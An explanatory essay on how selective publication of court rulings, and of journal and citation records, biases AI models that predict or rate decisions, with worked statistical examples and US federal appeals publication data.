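# How training on published decisions skews models that make judgments

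## Published decisions as training data

Courts, hospitals and scientific journals make far more decisions than they publish. AI systems that predict, make or rate decisions learn mostly from the published ones, because developers can find and copy those in bulk. Publication is selective, so the cases a system learns from may differ from the cases people later bring to it. Statisticians call this selection bias. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a tool for predicting lawsuits that learns from the courts of some jurisdictions and performs badly in others, where precedents, procedure and judges' habits differ.

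The same thing can happen within a single court system. A person in the United States who has lost a civil case in a federal trial court and has no lawyer might ask a chatbot how an appeal is likely to end. The federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, lists 41,824 new appeals in the year to 30 September 2025, excluding one specialised court, of which 20,878 were "pro se", or filed without a lawyer. Very few such appeals end in a published opinion, meaning one that the court designates as precedent for later cases. *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2021) found a published opinion in 2.1% of appeals by self-represented people between 2008 and 2018, or 2.8% excluding rulings that only refuse permission to appeal.

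Lawyers call a decision unpublished if judges did not make it precedent, even when the court posts it online. A chatbot's training text may well include some unpublished decisions, but McAlister (2023) reports that thousands a year in appeals without lawyers never appear on the courts' free websites, and so never reach usable commercial databases. A chatbot asked about such an appeal therefore relies on text in which similar appeals are scarce and the fullest accounts come from the few decisions that judges chose to make precedent.

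People without lawyers already use these tools, at least in the trial courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, study how generative AI has changed who files federal civil cases. They find that the self-represented share, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se*, a study of civil rights and other statutory claims, looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints that self-represented people wrote without a standard form. It flagged 13.9% of those filed since generative AI arrived, and courts were more likely to dismiss the flagged complaints than the others.

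### Three kinds of judgment-making model

A judgment-making model predicts, makes or rates decisions, such as court rulings, diagnoses or assessments of a hypothesis's merit. There are three main kinds of these models, and published decisions enter the training data of each in a different way.

A classifier learns from past cases with known outcomes and gives each new case a probability for every outcome on a fixed list. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, built one for civil lawsuits. They sampled 102,721 cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states and coded each as a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss or a settlement. They trained the classifier on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. At every new filing, it estimates the three probabilities from 98 features of the record so far, such as the area of law, the type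 of party and the judge's history in similar cases. The outcome it rated most likely was correct in 61% of forecasts. The data came from court dockets, the running files of everything the parties and the court submit, and so include cases that settled. Many earlier predictors used only cases that a court had decided, which leaves out a large share of disputes.

A general language model can also decide a case without special training if someone gives it the papers and asks for a ruling. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o this way on a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They kept to off-the-shelf models because they knew of no model built specially for judging and because judges and arbitrators already use off-the-shelf ones. They also had reasons to avoid testing on real published cases. Most disputes end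 without a published opinion, so the published ones are a selected group, and the model's training text may have included a famous case and its outcome.

The third kind scores other people's work. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to read a short research pitch and predict which of four tiers of journal had published the paper behind it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). In management, where they also recruited 48 journal editors and board members, the best model scored 59.2% and the experts' majority vote scored 41.6%. Even the lowest tier consists of papers that some journal accepted, so the scale leaves out ideas that every journal turned down or that nobody wrote up.

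### How published decisions get into a model

Language models are first pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. The text is unlabeled, and whatever is plentiful in it has the most influence. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the large collections draw on web crawls, books, code and social media, and developers usually do not publish their make-up in detail. Court decisions are included with everything else, and developers sometimes add more on purpose. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes an older legal model whose developers took BERT, an early language model trained on English Wikipedia, and continued its pretraining on 3,446,187 federal and state court decisions.

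Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task. Gong and colleagues used between about 2,100 and 5,600 examples per field, each pairing a pitch with a one-word label for its tier. For a pitch x with the correct label y, training lowers the loss −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that label. The loss is about 1.39 when the model gives the correct tier a probability of 0.25, and about 0.11 when it gives 0.9. Training therefore rewards agreement with the journals' decisions, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge are an imperfect proxy for research quality, and the loss includes no separate measure of that quality.

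Post-training follows pretraining and steers a model towards wanted behaviour. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The published record can replace these human comparisons. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained a judge to pick the one with more citations. They then used the judge to train another model to propose research ideas. This model writes several ideas for each prompt, the judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's share of wins becomes its reward. The idea-writing model therefore learns the preferences in the citation record without seeing any citation counts.

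Retrieval leaves the model itself unchanged. The system searches a store of documents for those most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), which tests models that argue and decide legal cases, access to precedents improved the models' rulings, though models did worse the rarer the type of case. The classifier of Lera and colleagues uses a related technique. For each filing, it finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that courts had already resolved and records how often plaintiffs won them. This comparison was the strongest predictive signal in the data. Any search of this kind can find only what is in the store, so if the store holds only published opinions, the closest match to an appeal filed without a lawyer may be a case in which the appellant had one.

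### Frequencies, facts and reasons

A model could take at least three different things from a record of decisions, and selection need not distort them equally.

The base rate, or how often each outcome occurs, is easy to distort. In the sample that Lera and colleagues drew, plaintiffs won 22% of cases, lost 44% and settled 34%. A dataset of court judgments would leave out the settlements, which would raise the plaintiffs' win rate to 33%. The base rate may be the most useful thing a chatbot could tell someone deciding whether to appeal, but it is also what a record of published opinions shows least reliably.

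A model can also learn which facts lead to which outcome, and this knowledge is more likely to hold for unpublished cases. A missed deadline, for example, can defeat an appeal whether or not the court publishes its opinion. A model could learn that rule from published cases and apply it correctly to unpublished ones, while still being badly wrong about how many appellants miss the deadline. The knowledge will not always carry over, particularly if judges publish the cases with unusual or finely balanced facts.

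A model trained on judicial decisions learns what counts as a good reason mainly from published opinions, since they contain most of the reasoning. Unpublished decisions are typically short, and Brown and colleagues note that some consist of one sentence giving the result. According to McAlister's *Downright Indifference*, nearly 90 percent of federal appellate work looks nothing like the opinions in law students' casebooks. Whether this makes published opinions poor training data depends on the task. They are a sensible source for drafting a brief, which needs arguments that persuade judges in a fully reasoned case. But someone deciding whether to appeal needs a forecast, and a model that supplies a well-reasoned opinion instead could easily make a weak appeal look promising.

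Selective publication is a source of error for a court predictor, which is supposed to predict all cases. Gong and colleagues, however, want their research-scoring models to learn this selection, because they aim to reproduce the choices of editors and reviewers. If those choices favour striking results over sound ones, a perfectly accurate model will too.

The central question is whether a judgment-making model learns the norms of the visible minority of cases and applies them to the rest. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* gives reason to expect that it does, reporting that bias in pretraining data leads to bias in outputs and that performance falls on topics where the available text is lopsided. But the public record also describes the hidden cases, in official court statistics and in law review articles about unpublished opinions. A general model pretrained on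 these descriptions could in principle answer that most such appeals fail, even if the opinions in its training text suggested otherwise. A classifier trained only on labelled cases would not have these descriptions to draw on.

Developers seldom disclose what their training text contains, so outsiders cannot settle the question by counting documents and have to test how models behave. The usual legal benchmarks are poorly suited to this. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that every legal benchmark they know of uses questions in which legal experts have already picked out the relevant facts and made the procedural stage clear. People without lawyers tend to bury the important facts in a long story or omit them. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle the appeal in the example, where the question would not come from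 a lawyer.

### How legal rules shape the data by accident

*Law as a Lamppost* (Freilich, 2025) argues that developers train models on public legal information because it is free, plentiful and well organised, although nobody designed it for that purpose. Court opinions, for instance, make up a significant part of The Pile, an open collection of text for training language models. The paper's title comes from a joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because that is where the light is. The rules that determine which legal information becomes public mostly exist for reasons unrelated to training, but they also determine which people and transactions appear in the training data, usually without anyone having intended it.

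Freilich's clearest example is software that drafts and analyses contracts. Private contracts are generally confidential, so a major bulk source is EDGAR, the database of company filings that the US Securities and Exchange Commission runs for investors. Companies above a certain size must file contracts that are important to the business and fall outside its ordinary course. These are mostly loan agreements, share purchases and employment contracts for senior executives. A model trained on them has many examples of chief executives' employment terms but few of the everyday agreements that make up most contracts. Freilich reasonably infers from the make-up of the filings that the software may work less well for the people and deals that are missing. This inference doesn't show how large the errors are.

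The argument also applies to courts. A judge who decides a trial alone often writes an opinion with findings and reasons, whereas a jury gives a verdict without explanation. Whether a judge or jury hears a case depends largely on whether the plaintiff wants money or an order such as an injunction, and that rule has nothing to do with data. Freilich expects automated judges to be better at New York law than at North Carolina law because New York has digitised more of its court documents. Even when judges deliberately leave an opinion unpublished, they are deciding whether to make precedent and have no reason to consider what a language model will later learn.

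Rules about which court may hear a case have a similar effect. Federal opinions are easier to obtain than those of many state courts, so a developer who wants examples of state law may take them from federal cases. But federal courts hear state-law disputes mostly when the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, so the examples are unlikely to include a quarrel between two neighbours over a few thousand dollars.

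## How selection changes what a model learns

A model can learn the wrong thing from published decisions even if every one of them is accurate. Some short algebra gives the size of the error. Let x be the facts of a case that the model can read. Let y be 1 if an appeal court reverses the lower court and 0 if it does not, and let s be 1 if the court publishes its opinion and 0 if it does not. Zadrozny (2004) set out the problem in these terms for classifiers in general in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*.

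Someone deciding whether to appeal needs P(y=1 | x), the share of all appeals with facts x that end in reversal. The training data contain only published appeals (s=1). Training lowers the average of −log p over those appeals, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies among them. The model therefore estimates P(y=1 | x, s=1), the share of published appeals with facts x that end in reversal.

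### From the true odds to the learned odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, connects the two quantities:

P(y=1 | x, s=1) = P(s=1 | y=1, x) × P(y=1 | x) / P(s=1 | x)

The equation for appeals that do not end in reversal has the same form:

P(y=0 | x, s=1) = P(s=1 | y=0, x) × P(y=0 | x) / P(s=1 | x)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one cancels P(s=1 | x) and leaves odds, meaning the probability of a reversal divided by the probability of any other result. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

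learned log-odds = true log-odds + log [ P(s=1 | y=1, x) / P(s=1 | y=0, x) ]

The last term is the error. The fraction inside it, the publication ratio, compares how often the court publishes reversals with how often it publishes other results in cases with the same facts. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the error disappears. A low publication rate alone does not cause the error, since a court that published 1% of reversals and 1% of everything else would leave the odds unchanged.

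A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. A court decides 1,000 appeals that look alike to the model and publishes 130 of them.

| | Appeals | Reversed | Not reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 130 | 39 | 91 | 30.0% |
| Unpublished | 870 | 52 | 818 | 6.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 9.1% |

A model trained on the published appeals learns a reversal rate of 30%, when the true rate is 9.1%. The court published 42.9% of its reversals (39 of 91) and 10.0% of its other decisions (91 of 909), a publication ratio of about 4.3. The true odds of reversal are 91/909, or 0.10. The learned odds are 39/91, or 0.43, which is too high by the same factor.

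Ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake. Developers usually hold back some of their data and check the model's predictions against it, but here the held-back cases would also be published ones, and about 30% of them would be reversals. On the published appeals, a model that gives every case a 30% chance of reversal has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives the true 9.1% has a worse loss of 0.79. Over all 1,000 appeals, the first model's loss is 0.43 and the second's is 0.30, but the developer cannot calculate those figures without the unpublished cases.

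### Why more published cases do not help

Suppose the developer collects 100 times as many opinions from the same court, and the court's habits stay the same. With 130 opinions, the usual 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate runs from about 22% to 38%. With 13,000, it runs from 29.2% to 30.8%. The estimate is much more precise but no closer to 9.1%, and the narrow interval makes it look more trustworthy.

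The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance, which comes from chance in sampling, plus the square of its bias. A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias, so in a very large selected sample nearly all the error is bias. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains that even a slight correlation between people's answers and their willingness to respond can make a huge survey no more accurate than a small random one. In the invented court, the bias is 20.9 percentage points, so estimating the reversal rate from two appeals drawn at random from the full 1,000 would give a slightly lower expected squared error than using any number of published opinions.

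Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, which could later be checked against official counts, show the effect in real data. In India, an online survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, while a survey with a median of 2,700 had an average error of 14%, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that two very large surveys in the United States overestimated uptake by double digits, even though they took steps against selection bias. It concludes that better data collection reduces error more efficiently than more data does.

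These surveys estimated a single overall rate. According to the Indian study, such surveys may still be useful for comparisons, such as whether one group has a higher rate than another. For court decisions, whether comparisons are still useful depends on what determines which ones are published.

### When publication depends on facts the model can see

Suppose a court publishes many of its tax appeals and few of its prisoners' appeals, but ignores who won when choosing which to publish. Within each type, published and unpublished appeals then have the same reversal rate. The publication ratio is 1 for both types, and a model that can identify the type of case can learn the correct reversal rate for each.

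The model may still learn the rate badly for the type that is published less often. Suppose the court hears 500 appeals of each type, and reverses 20% of the tax appeals and 4% of the prisoners' appeals. It publishes 200 tax appeals with 40 reversals, and 25 prisoners' appeals with one. The model learns the correct 4% for prisoners, but one more reversal among those 25 cases would have doubled it. The overall rate is also wrong, because tax appeals make up a larger share of the published cases. It is 12% among all 1,000 appeals and 18% among the 225 published ones. A chatbot asked about "an appeal", with no type given, could therefore give too high a figure even if it had learned the correct rate for each type.

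Zadrozny shows that when selection depends only on x, any method that estimates P(y | x) directly approaches the right answer as the data grow. This requires every type of case to have some chance of selection. If a court never publishes decisions in a certain type of case, the model can only extrapolate from the other types.

Zadrozny tested four learning methods on a standard dataset of adults, after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as people over 30. For logistic regression, which estimates P(y | x) directly, the gap between training on selected and random data narrowed as the training set grew. The gap did not close for a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats the features as independent within each outcome, made more errors as the amount of selected data increased. Decision trees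 did well, although the theory had suggested otherwise. The choice of method can therefore matter even with this comparatively harmless kind of selection.

### When publication depends on the outcome

A court might instead publish reversals more readily than other decisions, whatever the facts. The publication ratio is then the same for every case, so the model overestimates the log-odds of reversal by the same amount each time. With the invented court's ratio of 4.3, the model forecasts an 8% chance of reversal for an appeal whose true chance is 2%, and an 81% chance for one whose true chance is 50%. It would forecast reversal as more likely than not for any appeal whose true chance was above about 19%.

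The forecasts all shift in the same direction but stay in the same order. A lawyer could therefore still use the model to find which of ten clients had the best case, but a client couldn't use it to decide whether an appeal was worth the money.

Researchers sometimes select on the outcome deliberately. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss a dataset on international conflict with 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection. In logistic regression, this kind of sampling changes only the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of the forecasts. To correct it, the researcher subtracts

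log [ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

where τ is the share of events in the whole population and ȳ is their share in the sample. With τ = 0.091 and ȳ = 0.30, the figures from the invented court, this comes to log 4.3, or about 1.45. One outside number, the true reversal rate, is enough to repair every forecast. But the method requires random or complete sampling within each outcome, and courts do not choose at random which affirmances to publish.

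Cheng (2018), in *Selected Legal Applications for Bayesian Methods*, applied the same odds formula to real rulings on whether defendants in US criminal trials could call an expert on false confessions. Judges have more reason to explain a ruling in writing when they exclude the expert, because exclusion may seriously weaken the defence case and they may feel obliged to justify it. Appeals add to the skew towards exclusions, since most follow convictions, and a defendant who could not call the expert is more likely to have been convicted.

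Legal databases yielded 136 opinions from 110 cases, and trial judges had admitted the expert in 16% of them. Cheng estimated that the rate would be 28% if cases missing from the databases were included. If that is right, an exclusion was about twice as likely as an admission to appear there. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 79%, so the data are also compatible with no bias. Cheng also describes how such a skew could grow, since judges who look up earlier rulings and find mostly exclusions may exclude more experts themselves. Some of their rulings then join the record that later judges read.

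The publication ratio can also differ between groups, and then comparisons between them fail too. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) derive the odds formula with a separate constant for each group, assuming that selection depends only on a person's group and outcome. They discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The administration's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people more readily reported fraud by non-Dutch residents than the same fraud by Dutch ones, the data would have made nationality look like a sign of fraud even if the true rates were equal. Favier and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, not an established one.

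### When publication depends on facts nobody recorded

Selection does the most damage when it depends on something that affects the outcome but is missing from the model's input. For instance, a court may publish opinions that settle a new legal question, while nothing in the input marks the question as new. Selection can then create an association between unrelated facts.

Another invented court hears 400 appeals, half of them from appellants with a lawyer. In each half, 100 appeals raise a new question and 100 are routine. The court reverses in 20% of the appeals that raise a new question and in 4% of the routine ones, whether or not the appellant has a lawyer. It publishes its decision in every appeal except the routine ones without a lawyer.

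| | All appeals | Reversal rate | Published appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a lawyer | 200 | 12% | 200 | 12% |
| Without a lawyer | 200 | 12% | 100 | 20% |

A model trained on data that includes whether the appellant has a lawyer, but not whether the question is new, learns that people do better without a lawyer. This is false, and the pattern appears only because appeals without a lawyer had to raise a new question to be published. The model would forecast a 20% chance of success for someone with a routine appeal and no lawyer, five times the true chance. Recording which questions were new would largely fix the problem, because publication would again depend only on facts available to the model. However, the model would still have no published example of a routine appeal without a lawyer.

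*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) describes this mechanism for language models. Suppose one hidden factor is linked to the input, another is linked to the outcome, and both affect whether a text enters the training data. Even if the two factors are unrelated in the world, they become related among the selected texts, so the input comes to predict the outcome. In a medical example from King and Zeng, a researcher compares all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients had to seek care, find the right specialist and have the right tests, so the comparison mixes the causes of cancer with the habits of people who go to the doctor.

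No general formula can correct this, because the publication ratio now varies from case to case in a way that the published data cannot show. Zadrozny concludes that the true relation cannot be learned from such a sample unless the researcher also has the variables that controlled selection, for both the selected and unselected cases. The practical advice is to give the model every fact that influenced selection, even one with no direct effect on the outcome. This may be difficult for courts, because a judge's reasons for not publishing may not appear in the file.

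### Selective labels

An unpublished appeal still has an outcome, which a determined researcher might find in the court's files. Sometimes, though, an earlier decision prevents the outcome from occurring. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a model learns to predict whether defendants will fail to return to court. Only a released defendant can fail to return, so the data have no outcome for anyone the judge kept in jail.

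A model trained only on cases with known outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D=1), in the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), where D=1 means that a human decision allowed the outcome Y to be observed. For bail, this is the chance that a defendant with recorded characteristics X fails to return to court, among those whom judges released. The difference between this and the chance for all defendants with the same characteristics matters most when judges use information that is missing from the data.

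Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge notices that 40 of them have relatives in the courtroom, which the records don't show, and releases only those 40. Four of them fail to return, and 18 of the 60 who stay in jail would have failed to return if released. A model trained on the released defendants learns a failure rate of 10% for people with this age, charge and record, but the rate for all 100 would have been 22%. A court that relied on the model to release everyone with those facts would see more than twice as many failures as it expected.

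In reality nobody could know the figure of 18, which also makes it hard to compare the model with the judge. D'Amour (2025) gives an example from lending in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to automate decisions on very small loans. The company could use repayment records to check who was right when the model would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, but there was no record when the model would have approved a loan that the officer had refused. It therefore had no direct way to test whether the model could safely approve more loans than its staff did. Without further assumptions, analysts can only put upper and lower bounds on how well the model would have done.

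*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge who sets bail also chooses the amount, so whether an outcome is observed can depend on whether the defendant can pay.

Civil courts have selective labels too. When the parties settle, the court never rules, so a model trained on rulings has no examples of how courts would have decided those disputes, even if every opinion is published.

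### What changes for language models

The formula treats each case as either in the training data or out of it, but a language model's training text can include the same case many times. A famous ruling may appear on several websites, in later opinions that cite it, in textbooks and in the news, while a routine published opinion may appear once. Every appearance adds to the loss, so prominent cases get extra weight.

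The formula also covers repeated reports of a case if s is replaced by w, the number of times the case's outcome is reported in the training text. For cases with the same facts, the odds of reversal in the text equal the true odds times the average w for reversals, divided by the average w for other decisions. Publication alone is the special case in which w is always 0 or 1. If the training text reported each published reversal from the 1,000 appeals six times and each of the other published decisions twice, it would contain 234 reports of reversals and 182 of other results. Reversals would then make up 56% of the reports, although the court reversed in 9.1% of its appeals. Developers often remove duplicate documents before training, but a textbook's discussion of a case would usually remain because it does not duplicate the opinion.

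This arithmetic describes the training text, and a language model may not reproduce it. Besides any court statistics in that text, the model can learn from the kind of document it is continuing. It might associate long, signed opinions with one reversal rate and one-paragraph orders with another, if it has seen enough of both. Its forecast could then depend heavily on whether a question is worded like a law report or like a letter from someone without a lawyer.

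Post-training can change the forecast again. If the people who compare a model's answers prefer those that warn how rarely appeals succeed, the model will learn to give such warnings, whatever it learned from the case reports in its pretraining text. But post-training examples may also come from a selected record. For instance, the citation-based rewards that Tong and colleagues used would tend to reinforce a preference for prominent work.

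The user or a retrieval system can also put the true rate into the prompt. If selection depended only on the outcome, the true rate could in principle be enough to correct every forecast, because all the forecasts would be wrong by the same amount in log-odds. If a language model learned a 30% reversal rate from the 1,000 appeals, a prompt stating that courts reverse 9.1% of such appeals gives it the information it needs to lower its forecasts. Whether the model uses that information properly has to be tested.

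However, adjusting forecasts to an overall rate cannot remove a false association. In the court with 400 appeals, the true rate is 12% for everyone. Adjusting the model's forecasts to that rate would lower them to about 17% for people without lawyers and 10% for people with them, so the model would still forecast better odds for people without lawyers. The risk is probably greatest when the prompt contains little other information. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* describes the association that selection creates between input and outcome as perhaps a "last resort", and a model may have little better to use when it gets a short question from someone who does not know which facts matter.

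## Which court decisions are published and how the rest differ

The invented courts above had one filter, the judges' choice of what to publish, but a real dispute must pass through several before a model can read about it. The parties may settle, the court may end the case without an opinion, the judges may leave their opinion unpublished, or the databases may omit it. Researchers have measured most of these losses in the US federal courts, and some have compared the visible cases with the rest.

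### Settlements and rulings without an opinion

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explain why the disputes that reach a court's judgment are not a random sample. Suppose a successful claim is worth $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000 more than a settlement. If both sides put the plaintiff's chance at 80%, the plaintiff expects to gain $65,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $95,000. Any settlement between those figures is better for both. They will go to trial only if

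(Pp − Pd) × J > C

where Pp and Pd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, J is the amount at stake and C is the combined extra cost of a trial. Here the plaintiff's estimate would have to be more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's.

Disagreements that large are most likely when a case is finely balanced, so the clear cases tend to settle. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial then tends towards 50%, however strong or weak the claims were as a group. The theory assumes simplified conditions, and actual rates vary. In the sample of Lera and colleagues, for example, plaintiffs won 33% of the cases that courts decided. But the theory is still a reason to doubt that we can infer much about settled claims from the win rate among rulings.

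Siegelman and Donohue (1990), in *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, looked at the next filter, whether a trial court case leads to an opinion. They matched the docket numbers of the 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed in the federal court for northern Illinois between July 1972 and December 1986 with the legal database LEXIS. They counted any opinion in LEXIS as published, a broad definition that worked against their hypothesis. Even so, roughly 80% of the cases had no published opinion. This share includes cases that settled or never needed a judge, because Siegelman and Donohue wanted to know how well opinions represent everyone who sues.

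They report that the cases with opinions differed from the others in significant and predictable ways, and that some earlier findings about discrimination law changed dramatically when all the cases were included. The data are old and cover one type of claim in one district, but the same problem appears in newer sources. McAlister (2021), in *Missing Decisions*, cites Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020), who found that the federal trial courts look different depending on whether researchers use published opinions, the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis, or PACER, the courts' own electronic records.

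Trial court opinions can be skewed against the person who brings the case. Brown and colleagues cite Gertner's observation that judges typically write detailed employment opinions only when the plaintiff loses. This resembles the pattern Cheng described in rulings on expert witnesses. A model trained on such opinions would underestimate an employment claim's chance of success, while the appeals data below suggest a model would overestimate an appeal's chance.

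Many appeals also end before judges consider whether the lower court was right. According to McAlister, about a third of federal appeals in the year to September 2018 ended on procedural grounds, and the clerk's office closed three-quarters of those without a judge. Defaults, such as failing to pursue the appeal, made up 37% of the procedural endings, or roughly one in eight of all appeals. Commercial databases rarely include the orders that end appeals on procedural grounds. For one regional federal appeals court, the databases had only about 11% of the procedural endings from a single year.

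### The rules on publishing and citing opinions

Federal appeals courts once published nearly all their opinions. Grunwald (2018), in *Strategic Publication*, describes how caseloads surged in the mid-twentieth century, leaving judges with more opinions to write and libraries with more volumes to store. In 1964 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, encouraged judges to publish only opinions of "general precedential value". Unpublished opinions would save time because they needed to satisfy only the parties, who already knew the facts.

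Each circuit then wrote its own rules. Most list reasons to publish an opinion, which may include that it makes new law, applies a rule to new facts, disagrees with another circuit, interests the public, comes with a dissent or reverses the lower court. Where reversal is on the list, publication depends partly on the outcome under the court's written policy. The circuits also differ in who decides: in the Third Circuit, a majority of the judges on the panel does, while the Fifth publishes an opinion unless every judge on the panel agrees that it need not.

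Grunwald reports that the share of appeals with a published opinion fell from about 40% in 1985 to 13% in 2015. Brown and colleagues cite the courts' official figure that 87.8% of opinions in the regional circuits were unpublished from 2015 to 2020.

Publication rates vary widely between courts. The D.C. Circuit, which hears comparatively few criminal and immigration appeals, published 47.2% of its opinions in the year to September 2017. It made only 1.4% of the regional circuits' merits decisions (those that rule on the appeal itself) that year, but its share of the published ones works out to between 5% and 6%. A model trained on published opinions from the whole country would learn disproportionately from the D.C. Circuit's unusual mix of cases.

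Many circuits used to restrict or forbid the citation of unpublished opinions, partly because government departments and other frequent litigants could collect them more easily than anyone else. Rule 32.1, added to the federal rules in 2006, lets parties cite any unpublished opinion issued since 1 January 2007, although no circuit treats one as binding. Unpublished opinions are still rarely cited. In a collection of appeal opinions from the website Court Listener, Brown and colleagues counted 592,723 citations to published appeal opinions and 19,843 to unpublished ones, a ratio of about 30 to 1. Beyond their own text, published decisions therefore appear in later opinions far more often than unpublished ones do.

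### Which appeals lead to a published opinion

The fullest comparison of appeals comes from Brown and colleagues. They used the Federal Judicial Center's records of more than 400,000 appeals between 2008 and 2018, which give the type of case and the result but not the text. They also read and coded more than 1,400 unpublished opinions, drawn at random from six circuits, and sent the circuits a survey about their procedures. The records show these publication rates:

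| Type of appeal | Published |
|---|---|
| Appellant without a lawyer | 2.1% |
| Civil rights claim by a prisoner | 3.5% |
| Claim about prison conditions | 6.1% |
| Immigration | 6.3% |
| All civil appeals | 17.4% |
| US government was the original defendant | 24.1% |
| US government was the original plaintiff | 37.9% |
| Labour | 38% |
| Environmental | 59.3% |

An environmental appeal was about 28 times as likely to lead to a published opinion as an appeal by someone without a lawyer. Brown and colleagues do not claim that lacking a lawyer causes the low publication rate. Prisoners and immigrants face procedural hurdles that may leave fewer open questions for a court to settle, and environmental cases may raise more. The records also have gaps. For example, 7,389 of the 26,897 entries for prisoners' requests to vacate a sentence don't show whether the court published its opinion.

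A model's input usually shows whether a case is about prison conditions or water pollution, and often whether the appellant has a lawyer. Differences in publication rates between these groups are therefore a comparatively harmless kind of selection, but published decisions are scarcest for the people most likely to ask a chatbot instead of a lawyer. Those decisions may also be untypical, since a court that publishes only 2.1% of its decisions in a group's appeals presumably saw something unusual in the cases it chose.

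### Reversals, dissents and reasons

Brown and colleagues found that courts published 46.2% of the decisions that fully reversed or vacated the ruling below, 49.0% of partial reversals and 16.3% of affirmances. The difference fits the purpose of publication, because a lower court that has made a mistake needs to know why, and so do other courts that might repeat it. But affirmances are far more numerous than reversals, and many reversals are unpublished. Between 2008 and 2018, the circuits issued 24,369 unpublished decisions that reversed the lower court at least in part.

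These counts allow a rough estimate of how far the published record overstates reversals. A second set of figures, from Grunwald, covers 5,702 decisions in cases the Third Circuit heard between 2008 and 2013. Grunwald coded the outcomes by computer and checked 100 by hand. The coding was right for 98% of the decisions labelled as affirmances and 83% of those labelled as something else, mostly reversals. The table below combines full and partial reversals, and its Third Circuit column also includes cases sent back to the lower court.

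| | All regional circuits, 2008–2018 | Third Circuit, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals that the court published | 46–49% | 41% |
| Other decisions that the court published | 12–13% | 10% |
| Reversals among published decisions | 36–40% | 55% |
| Reversals among unpublished decisions | 9% | 16% |
| Reversals among all decisions | 13–14% | 23% |

In both columns, courts were about four times as likely to publish a reversal as any other decision. A model that learned only from the published Third Circuit decisions would estimate a reversal rate of 55%, but the true rate in this group was 23%.

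The publication ratio in the odds formula compares cases with the same facts, so this fourfold difference only approximates it. Part of the difference in the national figures comes from the type of case. Courts published only 0.3% of their decisions on certificates of appealability, the permission that many prisoners need before they can appeal, and none of those decisions counts as a reversal. The Third Circuit figures are better evidence because Grunwald removed appeals that special panels handled, including many immigration cases and appeals without lawyers. In a regression that also accounted for the year, the judges' political background and whether the case was criminal or civil, an affirmance was still 28.8 percentage points less likely to be published. A model that reads the full papers in each case would have more information than this regression used, so the ratio for cases that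 look alike in those papers could be smaller. It is still unlikely to be 1, because some circuits treat reversal as a reason to publish.

Dissents are rare in unpublished opinions. Of the 931 unpublished merits opinions that Brown and colleagues coded, nine had a dissent and twelve had a concurrence, in which a judge agrees with the result but writes separately. Dissents may be about as rare in published opinions. Grunwald cites an estimate that they appeared in only about 1% to 2% of those between 1993 and 2007, so the low rate in unpublished opinions may not show that those cases were easier. Some of the unpublished dissents were also substantial. In one insurance case from 2011, a judge wrote three pages on why the majority had misread the existing precedent.

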